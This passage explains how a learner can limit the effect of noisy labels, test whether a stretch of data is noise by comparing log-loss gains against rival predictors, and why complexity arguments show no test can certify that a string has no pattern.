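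This loss also limits the effect of a single wrong label. When a classifier gives the observed label a probability of 0.01, a small change in that probability changes log loss 100 times as much as it changes this loss. But a classifier may also give 0.01 to a correct label it hasn't learned yet. As with tempering, protecting against bad data therefore slows learning from good but difficult data.

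### Testing whether a stretch is noise

All these methods work better if the learner can tell which parts of its data are noise. One test is whether a rival predictor has lower log loss than the supposed noise distribution μ. If μ generates the data, the probability that a rival chosen in advance has a total log loss at least c bits below μ's is at most 2⁻ᶜ, because the ratio of the rival's probability for the data to μ's averages at most 1. Grünwald and van Ommen use this result to show how unlikely their mixture's low loss would be if the model were correct.

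Fair coin flips have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 1,000 bits that a compression program chosen in advance can shorten to a self-delimiting code of 970 bits. The learner can check its noise distribution in the same way. If the noise consists of fair flips, a rival hypothesis that gives each bit a probability of 1/2 gains about 30 bits of log-likelihood over hypothesis A after 41 noise bits. The learner would then have good reason to replace A's noise distribution and keep A's copying rule.

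A learner that tries many rules needs more evidence for each one. If a million different rules each predict 20 fair coin flips, we should expect about one to get all 20 right by chance. A rule of k bits should therefore gain more than k bits before the learner relies on it. The weights 2⁻ᵏ build in this requirement automatically.

Although the test can reveal a pattern, no test can certify that there is none. Suppose a program could correctly certify that some strings have no description shorter than a given length. A second program could search for the first string certified to need more than n bits, and print it. It needs only the certifying program, a few more instructions and about 2 log₂ n bits to specify n. If n is large enough, the second program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a string certified to need more than n. A certifying program of 1,000 bits therefore cannot certify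 any string as needing much more than 1,000 bits, although most strings of a million bits need nearly a million.

Time limits make the problem worse, because the output of a secure pseudorandom generator passes every fast test for randomness even though it has a short description. No finite test can rule out a pattern that has not started yet, or one that affects so few positions that hardly any of them have appeared.

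A learner can establish that none of the rules it has tried has gained more than a certain number of bits. It can then treat the stretch of data as noise for now and leave the untested or unsuccessful rules a small positive weight, so that they can recover if a pattern appears.
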